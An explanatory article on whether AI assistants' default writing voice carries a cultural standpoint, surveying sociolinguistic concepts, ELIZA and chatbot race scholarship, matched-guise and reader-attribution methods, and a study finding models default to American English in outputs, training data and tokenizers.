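# The Implicit Cultural Standpoint of an AI Assistant's Default Voice

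## What is an assistant's default voice, and how can it have a standpoint?

An AI assistant is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) that a company has trained to answer people's questions. A company that deploys one can give it a character, and a user can ask for Scots or for the tone of a formal letter. Often nobody specifies a style, and the way the assistant then writes, or speaks in a product with audio, is its default voice. Linguists, anthropologists and computer scientists have asked whether this voice implies a speaker from a certain country, class and culture, even though no such speaker exists.

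Suppose someone types only "How do I plan a wedding?" A plausible reply, invented here, opens with "Congratulations!" and then gives a numbered list of steps: set a budget, draw up a guest list, book a venue about a year ahead, pick a color scheme, ask friends to be bridesmaids and groomsmen, find an officiant, and get a marriage license from the county clerk. It ends with a reminder that this is the couple's day and they should do what feels right to them.

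A reader in Ohio would notice little here that seems tied to a particular place. But "color" is an American spelling, and so is "license" as a noun. The document itself is local too, since county clerks issue it in much of the United States, whereas a couple in England gives notice at a register office. The congratulations and the closing reassurance are polite conventions, and someone used to more reserved advice might find them a bit much from a stranger. The biggest assumption is that the couple plans the event, spends their own money and makes the decisions, while relatives come as guests. It is harder to spot because no single word expresses it. In many Indian families the parents host, and an astrologer may have a say in the date. A reader there could still use the list after adapting it somewhat.

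The place in the social world from which such assumptions look normal is the answer's cultural standpoint. A standpoint in this sense needs no childhood, passport or inner life behind it. It is a relation between a text and its possible readers, some of whom will find everything in it ordinary while others have to adjust. (The word also has a history in standpoint theory, which holds that social location shapes what people can know, and a neighbour in "positionality", the location from which someone speaks; both carry stronger commitments than the wedding example needs.)

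### Four things that can come apart

Someone who complains that an assistant "sounds American" could have any of these in mind:

- the variety, meaning the regional or social form of the language, with its spelling, vocabulary and grammar;
- the implied speaker, the kind of person a reader pictures behind the words;
- the values and examples in the content, such as the couple who pay for their own wedding;
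- the manners of the exchange: how direct it is, how freely it praises, whether it goes straight to first names.

They usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about all. But changing "color" to "colour" in the wedding answer would change only the variety of English. The answer would still assume a county clerk and a couple paying for their own wedding.

A chatbot's imagined speaker can change while its variety of English stays the same. In *The Racial Formation of Chatbots*, Marino (2014) traced the chatbot A.L.I.C.E. through several pictures: a robot maid, a metallic head, a pyramid with an eye, and finally a dark-skinned woman whom he read as Asian or perhaps Pacific Islander. Its English remained standard, with no markers of class or ethnicity.

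A dispute over the word "delve" shows the same separation without any pictures. In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Nigerian users answered that they had learned such words at school for formal writing, long before chatbots existed. A *Guardian* column then traced the word to African workers who had helped to train the system. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked the story against a large corpus of online news. "Delve into" appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023. Rates were highest in Asian Englishes, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This weakens the Nigerian explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the column was about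 business English and the corpus is news. In either case, an ordinary formal word led different readers to picture a machine, a Nigerian annotator and a well-schooled student.

An assistant's manners also don't have to match its language variety. Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, analysed a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney. Roose typed casually, mostly without capitals. Sydney followed the norms of written grammar but ended sentences with emojis in virtually every turn, so its variety was formal and its manner chummy. Some manners involve turn-taking rather than style. The same paper notes that speakers of Kaluli in Papua New Guinea prefer talk that overlaps and mingles. A chat window that allows one speaker per turn rules this out in any language.

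### Indexicality, markedness and the standard

"Colour" and "color" refer to the same thing, but the spelling also suggests where the writer went to school. Linguists call this indexicality, meaning that a feature of language points to a group, a place or an attitude as well as carrying its literal meaning. Roose's missing capitals index a casual online chat. Readers learn these associations, so they vary from reader to reader and can be wrong. Ugwuanyi calls the "delve" affair a case of "indexical projection", in which commentators attributed a word to a population although usage figures don't link it to that population in particular. People also treat a feature as showing what the group itself is like. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Quechua, where listeners may take speakers of the standard form to be more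 educated but less truly indigenous than speakers of local forms.

A form of speech is marked when people notice it as belonging to some group, and unmarked when it passes as ordinary. Whether a form is marked depends on the audience, which is the main reason a default voice can seem to its makers to have no cultural location. Rodney Jones writes in *Culture Machines* that the fact that ChatGPT has a culture "may be blindingly obvious" to people who talk and act very differently from the models.

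Power partly determines which forms pass as ordinary. Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is correct and neutral and that the others depart from it. Smith and colleagues adopt an older definition, a "bias toward an abstracted, idealized, and homogeneous spoken language", and add that no real community speaks the standard in its pure form. They argue that in the United States its norms are those associated with middle-class white men. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a paper on generative AI and dialect, makes the related point that people define standard and non-standard against each other and associate the standard with progress and the future. People can write in a standard variety without holding this ideology, as when a Ghanaian civil servant writes standard English at work but thinks no less of Pidgin.

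The ideology can cover more than grammar. According to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), conversational AI favours written forms over oral ones, explicit statement over leaving things to context, and using one language at a time over mixing languages. If so, the numbered list in the wedding answer is as much a cultural habit as the spelling.

Ugwuanyi calls language models "ideological actors". A simpler description is that the beliefs belong to the people who choose the training text, write the rating instructions and build the tests, and that their choices shape the output. Even that needs evidence, because a model might write one standard English only because more text is written in it. English has several national standards, each with its own norms. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how to train models to adapt to their users' English, reports results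 consistent with training towards a single standard but states that they do not establish it.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build an assistant in two broad stages. In the first, they train a model on an enormous collection of text until it gets good at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has no fixed voice. It continues any text in the style of that text, whether it is a legal brief or a teenager's forum post.

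The training text is skewed, however. By one estimate that Smith and colleagues cite, 60% of the language content on the internet is in English, which about 17% of the world's people speak. Filters that screen web pages for banned words also remove a disproportionate share of non-standard English. According to *Versteasch du mi?*, standard languages, universal schooling and mass literacy had together made text uniform enough for a statistical model to work on at all, long before anyone collected it.

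Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to make the answers they prefer more likely. Ugwuanyi reports that annotators are typically told to prioritise correctness, accuracy and consistency, and cites research with annotators in countries including India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines who felt constrained by quality rules built on Western norms. An annotator's nationality is therefore a poor guide to the voice their ratings reinforce.

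Training produces the assistant persona, the character the model presents when it answers. Some researchers have located an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how close the model is to that character. The model can still produce other voices. Jones and colleagues point to work from 2023 suggesting that human feedback dampens unwanted behaviour while leaving most of what the model has learned intact. This fits the everyday observation that users can ask for a different style and get one. The default voice is thus the one that training has made most likely when nobody asks for another.

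### Where the question came from

The question of who a chatbot sounds like is nearly as old as chatbots. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and reassembled the pieces. For example, given "It seems that you hate me", a rule finds "you" followed later by "me", keeps the words between them, and adds a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA stored its keywords and rules in a script, as data separate from the program, and scripts existed in English, Welsh and German.

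The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the school of Carl Rogers. Weizenbaum picked this setting because a psychiatrist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the doctor has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that users themselves contributed the background knowledge and insight they credited to their partner. In present terms, they supplied the implied speaker, cued by the therapist's manner.

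Marino asked what sort of person ELIZA's therapist character was. If ELIZA imitated language, he wrote, it was "performing standard white middle-class English", with no inflection that would identify a particular culture. His argument relies on markedness, the idea that readers take the dominant group's way of talking for human talk in general, so a text that seems to have no race has the dominant group's race. Marino draws on the sociologist Basil Bernstein, who held that middle-class speech favours universal terms over local ones.

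Marino relies mostly on close reading, but he also surveyed chatbot makers online in 2005. Those who preferred text-only bots said by four to one that they had given their bot no race or ethnicity, while those who preferred bots with faces said by two to one that they had assigned one. This is decent evidence that plain text struck makers as raceless, but not of what kind of person users imagined. Marino also infers from A.L.I.C.E.'s several wins in the Loebner Prize, a text-only contest for humanlike chatbots, that Standard English "reads as more human". Showing that would require the same program to compete in another dialect.

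The word "white" is also a problem, because plenty of Black American, Indian and Nigerian professionals write English indistinguishable from DOCTOR's. So the claim has to be about whom readers associate with this variety of English, rather than who uses it. Researchers could test that by asking readers.

Later archival work narrowed the remark to one of ELIZA's scripts. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Marino, had found Weizenbaum's original code in the MIT archives in 2021. They insist that ELIZA is distinct from DOCTOR, the script that produced the middle-class therapist. They document at least five versions of the program and a range of other scripts, including a mathematics tutor and a parody of Richard Nixon. The distinction loosely parallels the one between a text predictor and the persona trained into it, although ELIZA had no words without a script, while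 a predictor already has the habits of its training text.

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal take up Marino's sentence as part of a much wider claim that English-speaking Western culture mostly portrays intelligent machines as White. They examine humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images and films, and cite experimental evidence that people readily assign race to machines. When researchers tinted photographs of a robot to match human skin tones, 53% to 70% of participants gave it the corresponding race, and 7% to 20% chose "does not apply".

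Cave and Dihal argue that people imagine intelligent machines as White because the culture associates intelligence, professional standing and power with White people. They think it is not enough to say that mostly White industries depict people like themselves, since the same industries have drawn alien villains as East Asian. They also suggest that White machine servants allow a fantasy of leisure with no people of colour in it. The association with professionalism matters most for a default voice because, on this account, an assistant that sounds competent would sound White to anyone who has absorbed that association.

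Cave and Dihal's paper has much thinner evidence about voice than about pictures. Its passage on chatbots and assistants relies on Marino's reading, some earlier work on sociolinguistic markers, and two anecdotes from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. In one, a worker on Apple's Siri asked why the team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian English but not African American English, and the boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market". The story shows a developer making a commercial choice about whose speech to recognise, but it doesn't show what anyone infers from an answer on a screen. Cave and Dihal call their methods qualitative and say that their interpretations need further investigation. Later citations can omit that caution. Rodney Jones, applying the argument to ChatGPT, credits them with the view that AI counts as White by virtue of its "default ways of speaking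 and acting", though most of their material is images and casting.

*Toward Cultural Interpretability* approaches the question from linguistic anthropology, and race is only a small part of its subject. Jones and colleagues want to combine linguistic anthropology with interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what models have learned internally. Their central idea is communicative competence, the ability to speak in ways that suit the culture and the occasion, as distinct from getting the grammar right. When Roose asked the chatbot Sydney for its internal code name, it refused with an apology and a reason, as is expected in American English conversation. From cases like this, they propose studying whether models trained on English carry its conversational habits into other languages, which language variety will serve as everyone's default, and what social signals a chatbot's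 choice of words should send.

The paper's only evidence is one transcript from an early-2023 product, in which a journalist was deliberately pushing the chatbot away from its ordinary behaviour. Its claims about the model's internal representations are inferred from the output, and the paper concedes that without a look inside the network, its explanations of particular replies are conjecture. Its questions are more useful than its findings. Neither this paper nor its two predecessors showed readers an assistant's plain, unprompted text and asked who they thought had written it.

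## How can one measure who a voice sounds like and where it speaks from?

Researchers have four main methods for studying a default voice, and each suits a different part of the complaint that an assistant "sounds American". Counting spellings and words identifies the variety of English. A matched-guise test shows how far one feature changes people's impression of the speaker, while an open request such as "describe the person who wrote this" elicits their overall impression. To study values, researchers compare a model's ordinary answers with those it gives when told to be an American or a Saudi. There is no standard method for studying manners yet. Jones and colleagues checked the Sydney transcript turn by turn against conventionally preferred replies, which works well on one conversation but would be very slow on a thousand.

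### Counting the features of a variety

The investigator chooses pairs of forms that mean the same thing but belong to different varieties of English, such as "color" and "colour" or "apartment" and "flat". The investigator then collects a few thousand answers to requests that mention no country or style, counts both forms in each pair, and divides the American count by the total. If the American forms appear 180 times and the British ones 20 times (invented figures), the American share is 90%. The investigator uses pairs because a raw count of "apartment" would mostly reflect how many people asked about housing.

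That 90% needs a benchmark, since Americans wouldn't score 100%. Many of them write "dialogue" and "catalogue", and some British publishers prefer "-ize". So the investigator runs the same count on texts by writers of known nationality and checks that the scores differ by nationality. Word lists also miss differences in phrasing. To capture these, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) introduces DiAlign, a tool that looks up sequences of two to five words in American and British books.

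A scale that runs from American to British English has to place a Nigerian or Singaporean text somewhere between the two, and the score doesn't show that neither label fits. Counting features also weights them by how often they occur, but a single "y'all" after a page of neutral prose can determine where a reader thinks the writer is from. Researchers therefore need to ask readers what a text implies to them.

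### Matched guises and verbal guises

Lambert, Hodgson, Gardner and Fillenbaum published the original matched-guise test in 1960. They worked in Montreal and, according to Laur's *Evaluational reactions to spoken French and English in Montreal* (2016), wanted to elicit people's reactions without asking for their opinions directly. Soukup quotes their procedure in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. They translated a philosophical passage of French prose, which took two and a half minutes to read aloud, into fluent English. Four bilingual men recorded both versions, and two other men recorded one version each as fillers. Listeners heard the ten recordings in alternating languages, with each bilingual man's two readings as far apart as possible. The experimenters told them to expect ten male voices and didn't mention that they would hear some of the men twice.

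Only the ratings of the four bilingual men counted. Both English-speaking and French-speaking Canadians rated them more favourably when they spoke English. Because each man read the same message in both languages, the difference had to come from the language or from what listeners associated with its speakers. French speakers also marked down the French readings, which suggested a stereotype shared across the city rather than simple loyalty to one's own group.

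When no one person can speak every variety convincingly, researchers use a verbal-guise test, in which a different person represents each variety. The speech sounds more authentic, but researchers have less control over other differences between the speakers. One may have a warmer voice than another, for example. Using several speakers per variety helps. Comparing an assistant's answers with answers written by people in Ohio and Pune has the same weakness, since those people differ from the assistant in much more than their English.

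Soukup questions whether the disguise is needed. While preparing a study in Oman, Soukup tested the method on a young man whose aunt had made the recordings in Arabic and Baluchi, a minority language there. He lived with her and recognised her, but still rated her as much less educated when she spoke Baluchi, though a bit more likeable. This is only one listener, but his response shows that recognising a speaker needn't erase the difference in ratings. Soukup calls the undisguised version an "open guise". It suits assistants rather well, because users already know that one program can write in many varieties.

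Written guises are easier to make because an experimenter can change one feature without altering the rest of the text. *Black or White but Never Neutral* (Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater, 2021) used them to study a related question, whether readers see the default yellow emoji as neutral. First, 40 Londoners, half Black and half White, read 100 tweets without emoji and guessed each writer's ethnicity. The researchers used these guesses to find texts that both groups read the same way, including some that suggested no particular ethnicity to either group. They then made four versions of each of 24 texts: one with no emoji, one with a yellow emoji, one with a light-skinned emoji and one with a dark-skinned emoji.

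Another 488 Londoners saw each text in only one version and had to say whether the author was Black or White. The researchers mixed in 48 trials that asked about age or sex to make the purpose less obvious. When the words gave no clue to the author's race, both Black and White readers attributed texts with the yellow emoji, which many people considered neutral, to White authors more often than to Black ones. This tendency was stronger among White readers.

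Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024), in *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, applied the method to ChatGPT in August 2023. Japanese has many words for "I", which differ in the gender, age, region and formality they suggest. The researchers had ChatGPT hold the same short conversation using each of ten of these pronouns, then showed silent videos of the conversations to 201 people in two regions of Japan. Apart from small variations in wording, only the pronoun changed, and changing it shifted the gender and age that viewers assigned to "the AI".

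In speech, researchers can vary a single sound. Keaton (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Computer?*, compared "-ing" with "-in'", as in "working" and "workin'". For the human voices, Keaton spliced the ending from one recording into another by the same speaker. Computer-generated speech is too smooth to cut cleanly, so Keaton regenerated those passages. Székely, Miniota and Hejná (2025), in *Will AI shape the way we speak?*, point out that speech synthesis now lets an experimenter vary pitch, speed or voice quality separately, although the voice must still sound like a possible person. Finished products, such as the Siri voices that Holliday tested in 2023, differ from one another in many ways at once, so they have the same weakness as the verbal guise.

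Researchers have also reversed the test to measure how language models treat people's speech. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) measured which personality traits the models associate with texts in African American English and in standard American English. The results don't tell us how people hear a model's voice.

The guise method is limited when applied to a default voice because it needs a second version to compare with the first. Respelling the wedding answer, for instance, shows only how much the spelling contributes to the impression. To measure what the content contributes, the experimenter has to vary the content too.

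### Asking readers who wrote it

In open speaker attribution, readers see a text and describe the person they think wrote it. Coders who don't know where the texts came from then sort the descriptions by country, class, age or any other trait the readers mentioned. The results are hard to interpret without anchors, which are answers to the same questions by people whose backgrounds the researchers know. Without anchors, researchers can't tell whether readers who call most of an assistant's answers American may just call everything American.

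Texts by American and Indian writers can serve as anchors for placing the assistant's voice. Suppose readers in the United States think an American wrote 70% of the texts by American writers, 25% of the texts by Indian writers, and 62% of the assistant's texts. The assistant's rate is 62 − 25 = 37 points above the Indian anchor, and the two anchors are 70 − 25 = 45 points apart. The assistant's rate is therefore 37/45 = 0.82 of the way from the Indian anchor to the American one.

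Now give the same texts to readers in two other countries (again, all figures are invented):

| Readers in | American texts called American | Indian texts called American | Assistant's texts called American | Assistant's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 25% | 62% | 0.82 |
| United Kingdom | 85% | 20% | 80% | 0.92 |
| India | 80% | 10% | 45% | 0.50 |

British readers might notice the American spellings. Indian readers might recognize Indian writing and think a well-educated Indian wrote a formal, orderly answer. Each group's figure is correct for that group, and an average over all three groups would not describe any of them.

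A Canadian's answers might also score 0.82, so the figure doesn't mean that the text is 82% American. With 200 independent judgments of each kind of text, the 95% margin of error is about 0.19, so the true position could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.01. The calculation also becomes unreliable when readers can't tell the anchors apart. If they call 52% of American texts and 48% of Indian texts American, an assistant whose texts they call American 55% of the time gets a position of 1.75, which is noise magnified by dividing by the 4-point gap between the anchors.

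The best existing model for blind attribution is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. A chatbot then produced its own version from each writer's rating, notes or full text, which the writer could edit. The team showed both kinds of paragraph to 10,017 other British adults without mentioning AI. Each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 scales, including the writer's likely education, income and race, and whether English was their first language. Each writer contributed to both sets of paragraphs, so a difference between the sets couldn't come from the choice of writers. The statistical models also adjusted for some readers giving higher ratings than others.

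The study, though, looks at how a person's image changes when a chatbot writes for them. The models were arguing someone else's opinion on British politics, which is quite different from answering "How do I plan a wedding?" in their own default voice. The readers also gave their ratings on fixed scales, so the study doesn't show which of those 29 qualities they would have thought of without being asked.

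### Placing the default among the model's own personas

The last method needs no readers. The researcher gives a model a set of survey questions three times: as an American, as a Saudi, and with no persona at all. Each set of answers becomes a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Call the American persona's point a, the Saudi persona's point s and the default's point d. The default's position on the line from a to s is

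t = (d − a)·(s − a) / |s − a|²

The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results, and |s − a| is the distance between the two personas. The default is level with the American persona at a value of 0 and with the Saudi one at 1.

In an invented example with two questions answered from 1 to 5, a = (2, 4), s = (4, 2) and d = (2.3, 4.1). Then d − a = (0.3, 0.1) and s − a = (2, −2). The numerator is 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.4 and the denominator is 2² + 2² = 8, so t = 0.05, and the default looks almost purely American on this measure.

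But t covers only the part of the difference that runs along the line, which is 0.05 × (2, −2) = (0.1, −0.1). Subtracting that from (0.3, 0.1) leaves (0.2, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.28, so the default has moved about twice as far off the line as along it. A default of (3, 5) is a more extreme case. It has t = 0, a perfect American score, yet it lies 1.41 off the line, half the distance between the two personas. A default can therefore score near one pole on t without matching either persona. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026), which used this formula on a model called JEV, sensibly reports both t and the distance off the line.

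Whether 0.28 is a large difference depends on how much a persona's answers change when its prompt is reworded. If rewording "You are an American" shifts the American answers by 0.3, the default is indistinguishable from another American persona. If rewording shifts them by only 0.05, the default is distinct from the American persona.

### What can go wrong

Readers may know or guess that a machine wrote the text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which untrained people did little better than chance and training raised accuracy to only about 55%, though some of that work used GPT-3, a model from 2020. People who use chatbots a lot are much better at it. The cues they mention in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) include items in threes, very consistent formatting and tidy, optimistic conclusions. Uneven recognition is worse for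 a comparison between countries than equal recognition would be. If heavy users are more common among one country's readers, a difference in who recognises AI text can be mistaken for a difference in how the two countries hear the voice.

What people believe about a voice's source can change how they judge it. In Keaton's experiments, older adults were especially negative about voices they took for computers, particularly when those voices used "-in'". But people can still imagine a social type when they know they are dealing with a machine. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, told 1,060 American adults from the start that their chat partners were AI. One participant explained a rating by saying that the partner's knowledge of mixed martial arts made it sound "like my husband or brother". Blind readers show what the text alone suggests, while informed readers are closer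 to real users, who know what they are talking to. A good study needs both groups and should analyze them separately.

**Asking people to choose from fixed answers can create the impression of identity that a study is trying to measure.** Fadaei and colleagues told participants to judge the "performed gender identity" of their chat partner and required a rating after every conversation. The scale had a midpoint for "neither masculine nor feminine", and they reversed its direction for some participants so that a habit of clicking on one side wouldn't distort the average. Still, the ratings can't show how many people would have thought about gender unprompted. Robertson and colleagues went further and offered no "unsure" option, because if readers without an opinion pick at random, their answers should split evenly, and even a slight lean in the whole group becomes visible. This method detects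 weak associations well, but it can't show that any reader has a definite person in mind.

Open questions have the opposite fault, since people may not mention traits they take for granted. Fujii and colleagues asked "What kind of persona comes to mind when you think about this AI?" and coded the replies. For the five pronouns in that analysis, they counted 77 mentions of something rural, 62 of them for the pronoun *uchi*, and only one of something urban, although they had expected several of the pronouns to sound urban. They attribute this to standard Japanese being urban speech, which therefore doesn't strike people as regional. Similarly, if American readers never describe a default voice as "American", the voice may lack American features, or it may have so many that nobody there notices them. Asking readers elsewhere can help distinguish the two cases, as can following the open question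 with a menu.

**The wording of a request can change the result.** When Asseri and Asseri put their questions to JEV in Arabic without a persona, the default's position was 0.06 (almost American) with one form of request and 0.53 (about halfway to Saudi) with another. Fadaei and colleagues prompted chatbots to be "neither masculine nor feminine" and rightly warn that this is no substitute for leaving gender out of the prompt. A model instructed to sound neutral has already been given a persona. In products, a company's hidden instructions, the user's location or a memory of earlier chats may also have shaped an answer that looks unprompted.

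**The personas may be stereotypes.** When a model answers as a Saudi, it draws on what it has absorbed about Saudis, much of it perhaps from other people's writing. If so, the point s marks a caricature, and t gives the default's distance from it. Likewise, a default that lies far from the model's idea of an American might still be close to what actual Americans think. Guises written by a model have the same problem. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) used a language model to produce the Nigerian versions of 260 sentences, and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked their meaning and authenticity. That check should catch obvious mistakes, but it can't supply features that the model never knew about, and the paper acknowledges that the sentences reflect what a model has absorbed about these varieties.

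**Two anchors leave out most of the world.** Placing a voice between America and India doesn't show how close it is to Kenya or Jamaica, and readers who sense something Irish have no way to record it. Better material exists for English, such as the 18 varieties that *DiaLLM* (2026) draws from the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from countries where people use the language. But adding countries wouldn't be enough. Soukup repeats an old criticism that guise studies let one way of speaking stand for a whole group, when real people switch between several. And if the American anchor texts come from lawyers and the Indian ones from schoolchildren, a researcher may attribute to country a difference that is mostly due to age and education.

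### A study that would meet these objections

No single experiment will settle where a default voice speaks from, but one could avoid most of these problems at a manageable cost.

The study would begin with about 60 everyday questions, such as how to plan a wedding or complain to a landlord, collected from users in eight or ten countries so that the topics don't all come from one place. The researchers would ask several current assistants each question in three or four natural wordings, using fresh sessions with no persona or saved memory. They would use both the ordinary apps and the developer interfaces, where they can leave out the company's instructions. They would save every answer with the date, the model version and the user's apparent location.

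Paid writers in each country, of different ages and levels of education, would produce the anchors by answering the same questions as helpfully as they could, without using a chatbot. Half would write freely and half would follow the assistant's usual layout of headings and lists, because readers might otherwise identify the assistant by its bullet points and never consider its English. Each writer would also answer a short set of survey questions about values, for later use.

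The researchers would then create the guises by having local editors change the variety, the content and the manners of a sample of the assistant's answers, separately and in combination. For an Indian version of the wedding answer, one editor would change the spelling and vocabulary, another would bring in the parents and the astrologer, and a third would tone down the congratulations. Making or omitting each change gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the original. Other people from the same country would check that the edited answers still sound like something a person there could have written.

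Readers in all the countries would see about ten texts each, never two versions of the same one. They would first describe the writer in their own words, and could write that nobody comes to mind. Only then would they see a list of countries, social backgrounds and ages. They could tick several boxes, or choose "no particular place" or "can't tell". At the end they would report whether they had suspected that AI was involved and how often they use it. A separate group, chosen at random, would learn at the start that some of the texts came from an AI assistant.

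Reducing the margin of error in the invented example from 0.19 to 0.05 would take roughly 2,900 judgments of each kind of text in each country. With only American, Indian and assistant texts, and ten answers from each reader, the study would need about 870 readers per country, and somewhat more in practice because one reader's answers tend to resemble each other. Eight countries would need around 7,000 readers, fewer than Röttger and colleagues recruited in Britain alone. Every further anchor would require more readers, so it might make sense to measure two or three pairs of countries precisely and the rest more roughly.

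The researchers would also run the persona comparison on the survey questions, using personas from all the countries and several wordings of each. They would compare the personas' answers with the human writers' answers to the same questions to see how far each persona is from actual people. For every pair of countries, they would report both t and the distance off the line, along with how much each changes with the wording.

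Before collecting any data, the team would publish how it would interpret each outcome. If changing the spelling alone moves Indian readers' attributions from "American" towards "Indian", the variety of English was mainly responsible for the original impression. If the answer still seems American to them until the parents and the astrologer are added, its content mattered more. The most telling result would be a split between countries on the open question, with readers in Ohio leaving the box empty or writing "just a helpful person", and readers in Lagos and Pune writing "an American" for the same unedited answer.

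## Which English does an assistant write when nobody specifies?

When nobody specifies, assistants mostly write American English, at least in models from 2024 and early 2025. Nayeem and Rafiei put 600 questions to ten of these models. Half were search queries, and half came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They dropped every question containing a word from their list of American and British differences, so that the question gave no hint of which to use. Each model answered every question twice in a paragraph of about 50 words, once when told to write in "English" and once when told to write in "British English (en-GB)". The table gives the percentage of answers that their tool DiAlign labelled American.

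| Model | Developer's country | Search questions, "English" | Search questions, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 79 | 45 | 77 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | US | 76 | 51 | 75 | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 76 | 42 | 73 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 75 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | US | 69 | 46 | 68 | 38 |
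| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 75 | 42 | 73 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 24B | France | 74 | 48 | 72 | 39 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | UK | 74 | 70 | 73 | 67 |
| Velvet 2B | Italy | 73 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Falcon3 7B | UAE | 74 | 66 | 66 | 63 |

The developer's country made little difference to the default. Asking for British English lowered the American share by 24 to 42 points in the seven larger models, but only by 3 to 8 points in the three smallest. Small models may be worse at following instructions. StableLM, for instance, also overshot the word limit by more than 30 words on average. According to Ugwuanyi, the linguist Christian Mair also found that, in ordinary use, ChatGPT often went back to American norms after being asked to keep to British ones.

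### How DiAlign scores a text

Of all the two- to five-word sequences in a text, DiAlign throws out those that contain the names of people, places or organisations, and those made up entirely of words like "of" and "the". For each remaining sequence it looks up the frequency in American books (a) and in British books (b), using Google's collection for 1950 to 2022. The sequence then counts towards whichever variety uses it more, with a weight of

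|log₂(a/b)| × |a − b|/(a + b) × w

The first factor measures how many times more common the sequence is in one variety than in the other, on a scale where each doubling adds 1. The second shrinks the score when the two frequencies are close. The last, w, is 1 for most sequences and higher for those containing a word from the researchers' list, such as "color".

Suppose a text has only two usable sequences, "favorite color" and "at the weekend". "Favorite color" has a frequency of 8 in American books and 2 in British ones, and its weight w is 2. Its score is log₂(8/2) × 6/10 × 2 = 2 × 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, which counts as American. "At the weekend" has frequencies of 3 and 6 and no extra weight, so it scores 1 × 3/9 = 0.33 for British. The American share is 2.4/(2.4 + 0.33) = 0.88, so DiAlign labels the text American. (The researchers set w to 1.5 for listed words, which would give 0.84.) A text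 with a share of 0.51 would get the same label, and both would count equally in the table's percentages.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested DiAlign on 750 passages of American news from HuffPost and 750 of British news from the BBC. It labelled 93.18% correctly, with error rates of about 4% for one outlet and 10% for the other. If DiAlign correctly labels 90% of American texts and mislabels 4% of British texts as American, then GPT-4o's measured American share of 79% implies a true share p where 0.90p + 0.04(1 − p) = 0.79, so p is about 0.87. With the two error rates swapped, p is about 0.80. On these figures, the tool's errors make the default look slightly less American than it is.

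That correction assumes that chatbot answers resemble news, which is doubtful. HuffPost and the BBC differ in subject matter and house style as well as in their English, and removing names doesn't remove the subject. A phrase like "high school football" is more common in American books, so an answer about American sport could score as American even if its spelling is entirely British. An answer with nothing regional in it still gets a label. The 45% of GPT-4o's answers that count as American after a request for British English therefore didn't necessarily contain American spellings such as "color". The study has no answers to the same questions by British writers, which would show what score to expect. The fall from 79% to 45% is better evidence than either figure alone, because the questions were the same in both conditions.

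### American forms in the training text and in the models

Nayeem and Rafiei also looked for the source of the default. They compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms, of which 1,538 differ in spelling and 275 are different words, such as "flashlight" and "torch". They checked six public text collections used in the first stage of training, and American forms outnumbered British ones in all six. The American share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of unpublished novels for spelling, and from 61% to 75% for vocabulary.

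They found the same lean in 21 public datasets for post-training. Of 28.9 million matches, 76.17% were American, and the share rose to 81% in the data used to teach models which answers people prefer or consider safe. The lowest share was 65%, in a dataset written by hand by Databricks employees, and the highest was 90%, in one generated by a language model. Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations, where the share was 83%, which suggests that the lean doesn't come only from chatbots passing the habit on to one another.

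Counting words without their context also produces some false matches. The researchers dropped the pair "mail" and "post" from one dataset because "post" usually meant something on a website. "Program" counts as American even when it refers to software, where it is also the correct British spelling, and training data contains a lot of text about software. The verb "lift" wrongly counts as British because the noun is the British word for an elevator. These mistakes could shift the percentages somewhat, though probably not enough to reverse a result that held in all 27 collections.

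The next tests covered tokenizers, which cut text into pieces (tokens) before a model processes it. In eight of the nine tokenizers tested, British spellings took about 3% to 5% more tokens than American ones. The ninth, from Italy's Velvet, showed no significant difference. British vocabulary took 13% to 19% more tokens than American vocabulary in all nine. The tokenizer of StableLM, a British model, split every word on the list the same way as GPT-4's, which shows that a developer can bring an American bias into a model by reusing a component.

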